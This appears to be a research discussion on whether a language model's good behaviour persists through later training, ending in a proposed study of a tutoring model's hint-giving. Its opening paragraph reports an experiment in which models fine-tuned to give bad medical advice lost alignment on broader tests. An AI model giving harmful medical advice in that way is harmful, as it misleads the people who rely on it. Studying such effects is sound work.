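The same researchers tested whether good behaviour survives later training. They fine-tuned their model, which had been trained on beneficial traits, to give bad medical advice, and did the same to a version from before reinforcement learning. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores on three broader tests of alignment fell by an average of 0.10 for the trained model and 0.36 for the earlier version. The gap between the models was much smaller on two health tests. Because the earlier version had not been through any reinforcement learning, a long run of reinforcement learning for any purpose might have given the same protection.

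In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents that explained the reasons for good behaviour, and some of the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. This suggests training a tutoring model on explanations of when a hint helps, as well as on examples of hints.

A direct test would start with a model that already tutors well and put copies of it through at least five rounds of general training. One copy would use the model from each round as the reference policy for the next, and another would keep the original reference policy throughout. A third would also receive a tutoring reward on 5% of its data, and a fourth would train on the same tutoring conversations with an ordinary helpfulness reward. Each version would need several runs, because a single run could drift by chance.

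After every round, each copy would answer the same set of messages. Some would come from students who were practising and some from people who just wanted a result. Others would be ambiguous or contain a false claim. The researchers would count hints, clarifying questions and corrections, and check whether each was appropriate. Detecting a fall in the hint rate from 20% to 17% would take about 2,600 replies from each version, which is practical when no human has to take part. The researchers would also repeat the messages with an instruction to tutor, to find out whether a model that had stopped tutoring by default could still do it when asked.

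Real students would only need to use the original model and the final version of each copy. Each student would practise with one of these models and take a test without it a week later. A fall in hints would matter most if students who used a final version also did worse on the test than those who used the original. If they did just as well, the training might have removed hints that nobody needed.

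Outside researchers could run the same messages through successive releases of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They could show whether students were getting fewer hints, but not which part of training had caused the change. They would have to start before companies withdraw the older models.
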